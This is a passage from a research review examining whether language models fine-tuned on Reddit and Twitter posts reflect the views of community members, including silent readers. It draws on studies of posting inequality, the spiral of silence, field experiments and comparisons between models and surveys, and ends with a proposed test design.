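In some communities, posts come from many occasional authors rather than a small prolific core. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main subreddit about OpenAI's chatbot. The 89,346 people who wrote them posted an average of 1.53 times each, with a median of one. Only 32 people posted more than 50 times, and first-time posters wrote about half of the posts on a typical day.

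Even on r/ChatGPT, about a fifth of authors posted more than once, and they wrote nearly half of the posts. Posting is far more concentrated on the example forum, where a tenth of the authors wrote 73.5% of the posts. If support for a proposal were 30 points higher among repeat posters on r/ChatGPT than among one-time posters, the volume gap would be about 8 points. The same 30-point difference produces a gap of 19 points on the example forum.

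The study counted posts that start a discussion, not the comments underneath, which may well come from a smaller group of regulars. Comments make up most of what people write on Reddit. By the end of 2025, users had written more than 22 billion comments and more than 2 billion posts, according to Expanded Ramblings (2026), a statistics site that cites the company's annual filing. Dai and colleagues also left out posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, so their data omit some people whose posts nobody answered.

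Posts may be unrepresentative even when they are spread evenly across authors. Dai and colleagues note that people post about what they find new or feel strongly about. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, possibly because using ChatGPT for it had become routine. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot rose steadily after May 2024, although only 1.9% of messages in an analysis of ChatGPT usage were about companionship or social or emotional issues. A model trained on the subreddit could therefore overstate how much such attachments matter to the average user.

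### Do active users hold different opinions?

Hardly any activity records include people's opinions, so researchers have to infer them. Atienza-Barthelemy, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context*, collected 36 million tweets by 2.5 million users in the seven weeks around Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum. They picked 323 prominent users from two clusters, one containing politicians from parties fully in favour of independence and the other politicians from parties fully against, and fixed their positions at +1 and −1. They then gave every other user in the network, about 1.6 million people, the average position of the accounts that user had retweeted, and repeated the calculation so that positions spread from user to user.

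Of all the users, 55% ended up on the pro-independence side, compared with 59% of those with at least ten tweets and 67% of the most active, who had at least 210. Since 78.5% of users had tweeted fewer than ten times, a model trained on the pooled tweets would probably favour independence more often than the average user did.

Active users' positions were also somewhat more extreme. The average on the pro-independence side was 0.36 for all users and 0.39 for those with at least ten tweets, while on the other side the averages were −0.42 and −0.50. If both extremes post more than the moderates and do so equally, the average opinion in the posts stays close to the average among members, but a model trained on the posts will take extreme positions more often than the members do.

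This evidence is weaker than a survey would be. The method assumes that people agree with what they retweet. The researchers chose the 323 prominent users partly because they were very active and then placed them at the extremes, but 323 people are too few to account for much of the shift. The researchers acknowledge that estimates are noisier for people who rarely retweet, so part of the difference between light and heavy users may come from how well the method measures them.

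The range of opinion in the tweets also varied from day to day. On the busiest days, such as the day of the referendum, opinions became more varied because new people joined the conversation while the average number of tweets per user stayed at about three. On quieter days, most participants were near one of the two poles. This is compatible with the Naver result, in which a few users became more dominant as elections approached, because a conversation can draw in more people while its regulars also write more. The Naver result is also about how unequally people commented over the weeks before an election, not the range of opinion on individual days.

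Researchers can't assume that a correction for one community will work for another. On Naver, heavy commenters wrote a larger share of the comments in politics than in science, and r/ChatGPT had hardly any dominant posters. The correlation between activity and opinion probably varies at least as much, even between questions on the same forum. For example, heavy posters on a gardening forum may be unusually strict about pesticides but have ordinary views on what counts as a rude reply.

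### Readers who leave no record

These comparisons all concern the volume gap. On the silence gap, Reddit's public figures give little idea even of how many people read without posting. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, which combines people who write with people who only read.

In September 2025, Reddit replaced the member count on each subreddit's page with counts of visitors and contributions (Tubefilter, 2025). The old count included everyone who had joined and not left, so it often reflected a subreddit's age more than its current activity. The visitor count is a better measure of current readership. Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* lists 15.5 million weekly visitors for r/AskReddit and 4.7 million for r/news in November 2025. But the contribution count is the number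 of posts and comments. Ten thousand contributions could come from 10,000 visitors or from 200, and dividing contributions by visitors doesn't show how many people wrote them.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that r/popular, a feed of trending posts, shows what the most active users like, according to Stocktwits' *Reddit’s CEO Wants To Build ‘The Most Human Place On The Internet’*. He also said the feed gives the false impression that Reddit has a single culture.

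If Reddit published the number of people who contribute to each subreddit, researchers could calculate f in Meng's formula, the fraction of visitors who write. They would still need the silent members' views to calculate ρ.

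## What silent members think: surveys and a field experiment

Surveys of members suggest that people often withhold opinions they think are unpopular. If people withhold opinions at the rates they report, a minority making up 40% of members would voice only about 28% of the opinions expressed. A field experiment suggests that silence also depends on how hostile a discussion seems, which may have little to do with a person's views on the issues.

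### The spiral of silence

In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people are less likely to state an opinion when they believe most others disagree, because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look even rarer, which discourages more of the people who hold it from speaking. She called this the "spiral of silence". Some people, whom she described as the "avant-garde" and the "hard core", speak up anyway.

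The theory is about the majority people perceive, which may not be the real one. In an online experiment, Nekmat (2019), in *Polls Versus Commenters*, found an effect on opinion expression when people thought a forum's commenters agreed with them, but no such effect when they thought the wider public did. Forum readers therefore seem to judge the forum's majority from the comments, which come only from people who chose to speak. The effect may extend offline. Pew Research Center (2014) found that Facebook users were more willing to discuss a political issue face to face with friends if they thought their Facebook network shared their view.

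### Measuring what people hold back

To measure the spiral on Reddit, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate topics, because existing posts might leave out those that members avoid. They gave it the names, descriptions and rules of r/politics and r/worldnews and asked for 20 divisive topics for each, with a permissible comment on each side. On affirmative action, one comment argued that it counters systemic bias and the other that it could cause reverse discrimination.

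The researchers dropped seven of the 40 topics because the viewpoints were confusing, incomplete or not really opposed. They then asked 46 members, who had passed a quiz about their subreddit, to review the rest, and dropped three more. They drew 11 of the remaining 30 at random. Another 63 members saw each generated topic beside four that had caused arguments in real posts, and picked the one least likely to appear in the subreddit. They picked the generated topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

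For the main survey, the researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person named up to three political subreddits where they were active and chose up to five relevant topics for each. For each topic, they picked whichever of two viewpoints was closer to their own, then rated how strongly they agreed with it and how strongly they thought most of the subreddit agreed. Finally, they imagined a post on the topic where nobody had yet expressed that view in the comments, and rated how likely they were to express it from their main account.

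The survey produced 906 responses from 125 people, where a response is one person's answers on one topic in one subreddit. Zhao and colleagues kept 439 responses across twelve subreddits, from 58 people including 21 Democrats and 21 Republicans. They removed people who failed attention checks, responses of "don't know", and subreddits and participants with too few responses. They also removed 74 responses in which the participant thought the viewpoint shouldn't be allowed on the subreddit, so the results don't cover silence about opinions that even their holders think shouldn't be allowed there.

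Participants said they were likely to post their view in 47.2% of cases when they thought most of the subreddit agreed with them, and in 27.9% when they thought most members were neutral or disagreed. Elsewhere, the paper gives the first figure as 52.8%. The two versions add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share who were *not* likely to post. The difference between popular and unpopular views remained after the researchers accounted for how often each person posts and how strongly they agreed with the view.

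Of the 58 participants, 42 held at least one view they believed was in the minority on a subreddit they used, so people with unpopular opinions were not a separate group of silent members. The same person can post regularly about healthcare and say nothing about abortion. The effect also varied by topic. Participants were about four times as likely to share a majority view on affirmative action as a minority one, but on drone warfare they were slightly more willing to share the minority view.

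The likelihood of posting also varied by subreddit. On the seven-point scale, the average on r/politics was 3.15 for views that seemed popular and 1.68 for those that did not. On r/conservative, the averages were 3.98 and 3.10.

People who won't post a view may still vote for it. Participants would have upvoted about half of the unpopular views they were unwilling to post. They were likely to upvote 83.0% of the views they thought popular and 65.4% of those they thought unpopular, though the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for other factors. For eleven viewpoints, the preferred alternative among those unwilling to post from their main account was to post from a temporary "throwaway" account.

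Zhao and colleagues found that participants were less willing to share unpopular views on subreddits where moderators removed more submissions. They had expected stricter moderation to make people feel safer about disagreeing. People may fear that moderators will remove their comments too, or moderators on those subreddits may favour one side. Participants were more willing to share unpopular views on subreddits whose members they considered diverse. Neither factor was strongly associated with willingness to share views they thought popular. These are only correlations, and with twelve subreddits the moderation result could easily reflect something else about the stricter ones.

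### How a minority shrinks

Suppose 40% of a forum's members oppose a tax, 60% support it, and everyone knows which side is larger. If members comment at the rates in the survey, the opponents who comment make up 0.40 × 27.9% = 11.2% of the membership, and the supporters who comment make up 0.60 × 47.2% = 28.3%. Opponents are then about 28% of commenters (11.2 / 39.5). With the paper's other figure for popular views, 52.8%, they are about 26%.

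This is a silence gap of about 12 points, even counting each commenter only once. People probably overstate how often they would comment, but the gap depends only on the ratio between the two sides' rates. If both sides comment a tenth as often as they predict, opponents still make up 28% of commenters. Votes distort the balance less, since the same minority would cast about 34% of them at the reported upvoting rates.

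The spiral can also make a minority look like a majority. On the example forum used earlier, 41.3% of members support the proposal, but 72% of the posts do. If members on both sides conclude from the posts that supporters are the majority, the survey's rates imply that supporters will make up about 54% of the people willing to comment, so the posts would continue to make them look like the majority.

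Self-silencing might also explain much of the difference between members and posts on r/politics, where 58.6% of the active members surveyed were liberal, compared with 74.4% of the content. If liberals there believe they are in the majority and everyone else believes they are in the minority, then at the survey's rates, liberals would make up 71–73% of the people voicing an opinion. The close match may be a coincidence, because the 74.4% figure counts posts, not people, and prolific liberal posters could produce it without any self-silencing.

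The difference is probably not a sampling accident. Zhao and colleagues based the members' figure on 218 people, which gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points. They could rate only 59.1% of the 50,000 links they collected, but the liberal share of the unrated links would have to be as low as 36% to remove the difference. More seriously, the survey may not have reached typical members. Participants described themselves as active, and the quiz tested their knowledge of the subreddit, not whether they posted. The sample may therefore include some silent members, but people who take paid surveys may differ from both silent members and regular posters.

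The calculation for the 40% minority is less certain. Only about 100 of the 439 responses seem to have been about views that participants thought unpopular, and many came from the same people. The scenario was also hypothetical and specified that nobody had yet expressed the participant's view. On a real thread, somebody has usually already expressed the majority's view, and some members stay quiet because they have nothing to add. If that lowered the majority's rate of speaking up from 47.2% to 35%, the 40% minority would make up about 35% of those who speak instead of 28%.

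### Six forums built for an experiment

Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, studied silent members as well as active ones by surveying people before placing them in new forums. They recruited 520 people in the United States through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits averaging 87 members each. Over four weeks in the summer of 2024, the researchers posted statements on 20 political issues, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants could choose whether to comment, and they completed a survey each week.

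Of the 520 participants, 331 wrote at least one comment, and together they wrote 5,819. That proportion is far higher than on most forums, presumably because these people had agreed to join a paid study of political discussion. Posting was also less concentrated than on the example forum. Those who commented wrote an average of 17 comments, with a standard deviation of 19, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean was about 1.1, compared with 2.1 on the example forum. With the same correlation between activity and opinion, the volume gap would be about half as large.

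The researchers separately analysed whether people commented at all and how many comments they wrote if they did. They excluded people who joined but neither commented nor answered a weekly survey, because those people had probably stopped paying attention. Age, sex and other demographic characteristics did not significantly predict who stayed silent. Silent participants were more likely to see the group as toxic and polarized, and less likely to see it as respectful or knowledgeable. They also found the discussions less enjoyable and less constructive.

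Among those who commented, men wrote more, as did people with a strong interest in politics and people who said they often commented online. Commenters who saw the group as toxic, polarized and poorly informed also wrote more than those who did not. So hostility seems to keep some people from ever commenting, while those who can tolerate it, or who enjoy conflict, write more of the comments.

The discussions were fairly civil. A Google classifier gave the comments an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and participants' impressions of toxicity were only weakly related to the measured toxicity of their group. Oswald and colleagues found that people were less likely to comment in groups with more toxic comments, and also if they perceived more toxicity than the classifier's score would suggest. But participants reported their impressions during the four weeks, so some may have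 found the discussions constructive because they had taken part.

In two of the subreddits, participants could earn $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. The payments made participation significantly more equal, as measured by the Gini index, but the effect was modest for such a direct incentive. Two other subreddits had civility reminders and Reddit's automatic filters, which did not detectably change toxicity or how equal participation was. There was little toxicity to reduce, and the researchers reminded people of the rules without punishing those who broke them. With only two subreddits in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

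Votes may reinforce the inequality. In an exploratory analysis, people whose earlier comments had earned more upvotes than downvotes wrote more the next day. If members mostly upvote comments they agree with, people on the majority side get more encouragement to keep writing. Among members who comment, those with majority views could then write more, adding to the inequality that already exists because some members stay silent.

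### Do silent members hold different opinions?

The experiment does not directly estimate the silence gap. The article's main text reports no notable difference between silent and active participants in how their political opinions *changed* over the four weeks, but does not compare the positions they held on the 20 issues. The participants were also mostly liberal and largely agreed with one another, so the two groups could not differ much on many questions. Opinion was more evenly spread on immigration, vaccination, gender, housing and the regulation of social media, so these would be the best issues to check for a difference. The researchers have published anonymized data as *Reddit discussion field experiment* (2025), which may make it possible to compare the two groups' positions.

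The results suggest which gap each characteristic is likely to affect. Sex and political interest predicted how much people wrote, so they contribute to the volume gap to the extent that men's opinions differ from women's, or the opinions of people who follow politics closely differ from everyone else's. Tolerance of hostility predicted who stayed silent, so it can create a silence gap on any question where people who tolerate hostility disagree with those who are sensitive to it. Sex did not predict who stayed silent.

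Suppose half of a forum's members tolerate hostility, and they make up three-quarters of the people who post. If 50% of the tolerant members and 40% of the others support a tax, support is 45% among members and 47.5% among posters, so the silence gap is only 2.5 points. The two groups might differ much more on whether moderators should remove more insults. If 30% of the tolerant members and 70% of the others want more removals, then 50% of members want them, but only 40% of posters do. A community-tuned model could therefore be nearly right about members' views on taxes but quite wrong about how they want to treat one another.

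Gong, Lim and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *On Unravelling Opinions of Issue Specific-Silent Users in Social Media*. They surveyed Twitter and Facebook users about particular issues and examined what the same people had posted. More than half of the users interested in an issue never posted about it, and their opinions were likely to be distributed differently from those of users who did. This is evidence of a silence gap, although many of the silent users posted about other things. Gong and colleagues also tried to predict the silent users' opinions from their other posts and their views on other issues, an approach that can't help with members who post nothing.

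Among people who commented in the field experiment, those who saw a larger distance between their own views and the group's wrote more. This is compatible with the spiral of silence if most people in a minority say nothing while a few argue constantly. Zhao and colleagues asked whether people would speak at all, whereas this result covers only people who commented. Arguing with a group may also make it seem more distant.

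Prolific dissenters could even make the pooled posts look more representative. If opponents of the tax make up 28% of the people who comment, but each writes one and a half times as much as a supporter, they produce 37% of the comments, close to their 40% share of the members. But those comments would come from the opponents most willing to argue, and a model trained on them would probably give a poor account of why the quieter opponents object.

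Oswald, Schulz, Hertwig and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, review research on this difference between people who produce political content and people who only consume it. They report that the pattern holds across periods, platforms and cultures, and warn that it can mislead both citizens and researchers. According to Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, the review argues that the most outspoken users can give observers the wrong idea of how varied opinion is, as well as which side is larger. The review leaves open why some users stay passive.

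The review also suggests that people who repeatedly see a stance presented as widely accepted may come to adopt it. If so, the silence gap could shrink because silent members' views move towards those in the posts, and a model that was wrong about a forum's members one year might be right a few years later.

### Where moderators and members disagree

People besides silent members may also have different values from those who shape a forum. In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits. They asked about nine values, including safety, trustworthiness and democracy, which they defined as community input into moderators' decisions. For each value, users rated the current state of the subreddit, said whether it should change and ranked the value's importance. The list grew out of their earlier paper, *Making Online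 Communities ‘Better’*, for which they asked 212 members of 627 subreddits what they valued.

Democracy was among the largest disagreements between moderators and ordinary members of the same subreddit. On an eleven-point scale, moderators rated their communities at 5.57 for democracy, while other members rated them at 6.51. Moderators also ranked democracy lower among the nine values, at an average of 7.22 compared with 5.84. Both groups leaned towards more democracy, with an average desired change of 0.15 for moderators, which is slight, and 0.35 for other members. The paper's claim that moderators want their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do therefore overstates the conflict. Moderators cared more than other members about safety and about people engaging with one another.

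Moderators can act on these preferences by removing posts, so the posts that remain on a forum may understate how much say its members want. The survey did not compare people's answers with what moderators removed, so it can't show whether this happens.

Members of the same subreddit also disagreed with one another 47.4% more about how safe it currently was than about the current state of the other values. Weld and colleagues suspect that those who feel unsafe have often had bad experiences there. If hostility also keeps these members from posting, as the field experiment suggests, the posts will make a community seem safer than many members find it.

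Users with fewer than 67 points of karma, Reddit's running total of votes on a user's contributions, rated their communities as slightly more inclusive than popular users did, by 0.29 points on the eleven-point scale. They also cared less about inclusion and were not generally more dissatisfied. Low karma is only a rough sign that someone posts little, since newcomers and people whose posts nobody likes can have low karma too. The survey reached only people who considered themselves members, and those who felt most excluded may have already left.

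*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that in some types of community, including those devoted to news, members viewed moderators more favourably where rules were strictly enforced. Members also thought better of moderators who had been active in the community both before and while moderating it. Strict moderation of a political news forum could therefore be popular with most members even if it discourages those with minority views from posting them.

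## Community-tuned models compared with surveys of the same group

Researchers have to ask a community-tuned model and the group's members the same questions to find out whether the model reflects the members' views or those in the group's posts. Only a few have done so, and no study seems to have compared one model with both a group's heavy posters and a survey of all its members. In the closest comparisons, the models' clearest mistakes about public opinion were already in the posts.

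### Partisan tweets and a national survey

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues ran what seems to be the first direct test. They started with 1.07 million active Twitter users in the United States. They classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. This gave them about 183,000 Democrats and 72,000 Republicans, and excluded three-quarters of the users, including everyone who followed politicians from both parties.

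The researchers had each party's GPT-2 model complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. They used the average sentiment of the completions, on a scale from −1 to 1, as a measure of the model's warmth towards Biden. They did this for 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as feminists and labor unions. In April 2020 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked 3,080 adults to rate the same 30 figures and groups on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the tweets was posted after the day that survey began.

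A prediction about an item counted as correct if the party whose model gave the warmer response also gave the higher rating in the survey. With the best wording, the models averaged 97.33% correct over five runs, with one mistake in each of four runs and none in the fifth. A keyword search that averaged the sentiment of the tweets mentioning each name got 28 of the 30 items right (93.33%). GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model not fine-tuned on these tweets, got the same score when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think".

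Fine-tuning therefore gained about one item out of 30. Even that gain is uncertain, because these figures are for the best of several prompt wordings, judged on the same 30 items. With only the name as a prompt, the fine-tuned models were right 84.67% of the time. But keeping the two parties' tweets apart clearly mattered. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a single model on all the tweets and told it which party to speak for, it never scored above 53%, although answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70%.

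### Exaggerated partisans would pass too

The test checks only whether the models correctly predict which party is warmer. In the survey, Democrats gave Donald Trump an average of 18 and Republicans gave him 78. Models that put him at 2 and 98 would pass, just like models that got both numbers right. If the people who tweet most are simply more partisan than others on their side, models that copy them will exaggerate the distance between the parties but never reverse the order, so the test won't detect the error.

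Heavy tweeters could also differ from other partisans in less predictable ways without affecting the score. On half of the items, the parties' averages were about 30 points or more apart, so one party's model could be wrong by nearly that much and still be scored as correct. Only five items had gaps of less than ten points (Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people, and Anthony Fauci), and the best model's mistake was on one of these, white people.

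Jiang and colleagues also ranked the 16 public figures by how warmly each model wrote about them. Both models put Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, near the top. In the survey, Democrats ranked him 11th and Republicans 8th, but the keyword search, which used the tweets directly, put him first among Democrats and third among Republicans. The models had learned accurately from tweets that were a poor guide to the two parties' views.

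The researchers attribute this to the kind of people who use Twitter. The volume of tweets from Yang's admirers may also have contributed. The Democratic tweets mentioned "Yang" 4,443 times and "Klobuchar" 1,958 times, although Democrats in the survey liked Yang and Amy Klobuchar about equally. Yang still counts as a success in the 97.33%, because Democrats liked him more than Republicans did.

The Yang result can't show whether heavy posters caused the error. The survey covered Democrats and Republicans nationwide, including people who never used Twitter, while the tweets came from users with at least ten original tweets both before and after the 2020 election period. The error could come from who joins Twitter, who tweets after joining, or how much each user tweets.

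### A yardstick weighted by tweets

Later work moved from two parties to smaller communities that had no surveys. He, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Tweets*, divided 135,000 Twitter users into communities by the news outlets they shared, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model for each of the 20 largest. They included only users with more than 100 followers who had tweeted at least one link to a news article.

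The estimate of each community's views combined liberals' and conservatives' average ratings from the same national survey, in proportion to the community's liberal and conservative tweets. The survey benchmark is therefore itself weighted by posts rather than users. Across the whole dataset, about 89,000 liberals wrote 19 million tweets and 45,000 conservatives wrote 22 million, so liberals were 66% of the users but wrote only 46% of the tweets. If we substitute party averages for the liberal and conservative ones, Trump's rating is about 50 when weighted by tweets and 38 when weighted by users.

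A model that counted every user equally would give a figure closer to 38, and could therefore look less accurate than one that gave more weight to users who tweeted more. *Reading Between the Tweets* reports that its models agreed with the benchmark better than earlier methods did, but that agreement is not evidence that they represented the typical user.

### Questions written from the same posts

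Other researchers stopped using surveys. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He and colleagues trained models on answers written by GPT-4o and also tested them on questions that GPT-4o had written from the same subreddits' comments. They set aside 15% of the batches of comments so that the test questions would be based on comments the models had not trained on. But those comments came from the same posters, in roughly the same proportions.

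On the example forum used earlier, 72% of posts support the proposal but only 41% of members do. About 36 of 50 randomly chosen posts would be supportive, so GPT-4o would presumably record "support" as the community's answer. A model trained on the posts would also answer "support". The test would mark that answer correct and the view of most members wrong.

If 90% of the silent members supported the proposal instead of 40%, the posts would be the same, and so would the training material, the reference answers and the model's score. This kind of test therefore can't detect a silence gap, however many questions it contains. It can't detect a volume gap either, because the reference answers give people who post a lot the same extra weight as the training does.

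Human checks do not solve the problem if the checkers also rely on the posts. He and colleagues told their annotators to search each subreddit and learn its views from the discussions. On 20 political questions with four options each, the annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of answers for r/Liberal but only 55% for r/Conservative. The reference answers may therefore be unreliable even as a summary of what people posted.

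The researchers tried to ask the members directly by posting the questions in the subreddits. Moderators immediately removed the posts, and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts.

Such tests can still show whether a model learned anything that carries over to new subjects. On political topics missing from the training material, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 agreed with the reference answers 60.9% of the time when the prompt also named the subreddit, compared with 54.9% without fine-tuning.

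Chen, He and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach in *STEER-BENCH* to 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree, and produced 5,552 multiple-choice questions. They hid the subreddits' names from GPT-4o so it would have to rely on the comments. The best of 13 models chose the reference answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for the human experts, four people familiar with Reddit. The experts' agreement with the reference answers shows that those answers fit what informed readers expect of each forum, but readers form those expectations largely from the posts.

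GPT-4o also wrote the questions to draw different answers from the two communities, so the benchmark provides little information about subjects on which their members agree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's answers may miss the diversity of views within a community.

*RedditPersona* covers 112 subreddits and 301,429 profiles of active users, but Ghaffari and colleagues also evaluated their models only against Reddit text. They compared five ways of dividing users into communities. Grouping users by subreddit made it easiest for a classifier to tell which community a model's reply was meant to come from, with a score of 0.26 compared with about 0.10 for guessing. But those replies resembled real comments less closely overall than replies from the other four groupings.

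One possible reason is that the models overused each subreddit's distinctive words and subjects. Much of what real members write could appear anywhere, so a model that sounds unmistakably like its forum may be exaggerating it. Similarly, an extreme partisan would pass a test of which party a group feels warmer toward, despite exaggerating the group's views.

The newest benchmarks are much broader but still depend on people who take part by commenting or voting. Wen and colleagues found that describing the community to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro brought the model's average attitudes much closer to those in 207 subreddits, but they measured the subreddits' attitudes from comments. Lin and Wei cover 6,919 communities and use votes to measure how divided each one is.

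### Weekly models and weekly polls

The best evidence on how a model's answers follow its training text comes from Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*. They collected 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British users from November 2019 to June 2020 and fine-tuned a separate version of Llama 3 on each week's tweets. They then gave each version a question from YouGov's weekly poll of about 2,000 British adults, who choose the moods they have felt from a list of twelve.

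For fear, happiness, sadness, frustration, boredom and energy, the models' answers rose and fell with the poll. Fear peaked in both on 23 March 2020, when the government announced the first Covid-19 lockdown. The models also showed a second peak in fear, absent from the poll, around 1 June, as the lockdown eased. Other moods matched poorly, and optimism moved in the opposite direction from the poll.

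An ordinary emotion classifier also made both of these mistakes on the same tweets. As with Yang, the error seems to have been in the posts already. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that worried people may have been tweeting more in June, or that people express emotions differently on Twitter than in surveys.

The researchers also tested how the mix of training text affects the answers. They trained models on 1,163 tweets, varying the mix in steps of 10% from all happy to all sad, and repeated the experiment ten times. The probability of the answer "happy" rose almost in a straight line with the share of happy tweets, as the mixture formula predicts. This suggests that someone who writes twice as many sad tweets has about twice the influence on the answer.

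The comparison with YouGov covers only the timing of changes in mood, because Ahnert and colleagues rescaled each mood, in both the poll and the models' answers, to run from 0 to 1. If Twitter users had been twice as frightened as everybody else every week, the correlation would still have been perfect. The researchers attribute the relative probabilities of different answers to the base model's pre-training rather than the tweets. They also removed accounts with very high or very low activity, so the study provides little evidence about heavy posters or silent members.

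Models trained with a higher learning rate and eight passes through the data predicted the tweets better, but their answers matched the poll much less well. The researchers think these models had become too specialized in tweets to answer survey questions. A lower prediction error on a community's posts, like the one Ghaffari and colleagues report, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model reflects the community's opinions better.

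### Models of what people read

Community members who never post still read. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained models on what an audience consumes instead of what it writes. They fine-tuned BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. They then had it complete statements based on Pew Research Center surveys, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary".

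The researchers divided the fine-tuned model's probability for each answer by the original model's, to separate the effect of the news from the opinions already in BERT. The results had a correlation of 0.46 with the answers of people who named that outlet as their main source of news, compared with 0.27 for BERT without fine-tuning. Predictions were more accurate for audiences that followed the news closely.

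The method worked much less well on consumer confidence, where the overall correlation was 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the national economy had changed, but negative for questions about people's own past circumstances. This may be because news coverage contains more information about the economy than about its readers' finances.

This suggests weighting a forum's posts by how many members read them. A model tuned this way might come closer to the views of silent members who read often and trust what they read. It would probably represent poorly the views of members who read the forum but dislike it, as many silent participants did in the field experiment by Oswald and colleagues. The news audiences had chosen their outlets, perhaps because they already agreed with them, so the correlation doesn't show that reading changed anyone's opinion.

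### When the training data leaves people out

A model may be able to make up for some of the people missing from its training data. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on a survey about Germany's 2017 election, each on the answers of a single unrepresentative group. The groups were students (6% of respondents), residents of the eastern state of Thuringia (5%) and unemployed people (2%). The models then predicted the votes of a random fifth of all respondents from details such as age, education, religiosity and political leaning.

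The larger models trained on data from students came considerably closer to the actual vote shares than standard statistical methods or models without fine-tuning. The researchers think the models combined what they learned from the student data with knowledge of German voters from pre-training. The advantage was smaller for Thuringia and disappeared for unemployed people, for whom GPT-4o without fine-tuning did best.

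So opinions left over from the base model are sometimes useful. But Holtdirk and colleagues knew a great deal about each person whose vote they were predicting, and their predictions got worse when they removed just one detail, the party the person identified with. Researchers studying a forum usually know nothing about individual silent members, and a base model's training data probably includes much more about German voters than about the people who silently read a particular subreddit.

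Fine-tuning on posts can also bring a model closer to survey respondents in general. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) divided social media users into 25 clusters using the posts each user had written, liked or reposted. They fine-tuned four base models on each cluster and scored them on SimBench, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with the distribution of human answers to the same questions.

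The average score improved for three of the four models, although Llama 3.1's gain of 1.2 points was small compared with the differences between its 25 versions. The fourth model's score fell slightly, but it had already done well because of earlier training on human behaviour. The human answers came from people other than the users whose posts the models were trained on, so the result can't show whose views within a cluster a model represents.

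Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also combined the 25 versions of each model, weighting them so that the combined answers matched the human ones as closely as possible. For the best base model, the combination scored 17.1, compared with 14.6 for the best single version. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because they chose the weights using the benchmark's own questions. But the same method could use survey data to weight each part of a community, instead of weighting it by how much its members post.

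### The same people's tweets and survey answers

None of these studies had both posts and survey answers from the same people. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) collected both for *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*. Respondents to a large US survey could volunteer their Twitter names, and 15,160 gave valid ones. Only 7,943 of those accounts had ever tweeted, and 1,338 (9% of the 15,160) had tweeted about Covid-19 vaccines.

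The researchers chose 1,129 people with low, moderate or high activity and labelled their tweets on Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines as for, against or neutral. They did not fine-tune a model. When people expressed a clear view in the survey, their tweets usually matched it. Among people whose survey answers were not neutral, more than 90% of those whose tweets seemed to oppose vaccines also opposed them in the survey.

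But the annotators almost never confidently identified a neutral position from a tweet, although 44% of survey respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns. Part of this difference comes from the survey's definition of "neutral", which included people who were somewhat likely to get vaccinated. Still, a model trained on these tweets would probably be too certain about vaccines, even if every author had equal weight. The volume gap and the silence gap don't cover this error, because both are based on the assumption that posts express what their authors think.

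### A test that could tell the groups apart

A decisive test would need to study posts, posters and members who only read, all in one community. Researchers would survey a random sample of all the forum's members and ask permission to link their answers to their accounts. The platform could draw the sample from its visitor records, which would also avoid the trouble He and colleagues had with moderators.

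For each question, the researchers would use the survey answers to calculate a member-weighted average, an author-weighted average, and a post-weighted average, which counts each poster's answer in proportion to how much they had written on the subject. They would then fine-tune a model on the forum's posts, ask it the same questions many times in several wordings at a temperature of 1, and record how often it gave each answer.

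On the example forum, support of about 72% would suggest that the model represents the posts, while 53% would suggest the authors and 41% the members. One question would not be enough, because a model whose answer falls partway between the base model's answer and the view in the posts could match any of these figures by chance. With a hundred questions on which the three averages differ, researchers could see which average the model matches most closely. They should also check whether the base model's answers are a closer match.

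The survey would have to include far more heavy posters than a simple random sample would. If a forum follows the 90-9-1 rule, in which 90% of members only read, 9% post occasionally and 1% post heavily, 1,000 randomly chosen members would include about ten heavy posters. The survey could instead interview 400 people from each group, which would give a margin of error of about five points within each, and then weight the groups back to their real sizes. The forum would need at least 40,000 members to have 400 heavy posters, and many more if most of them refused to take part.

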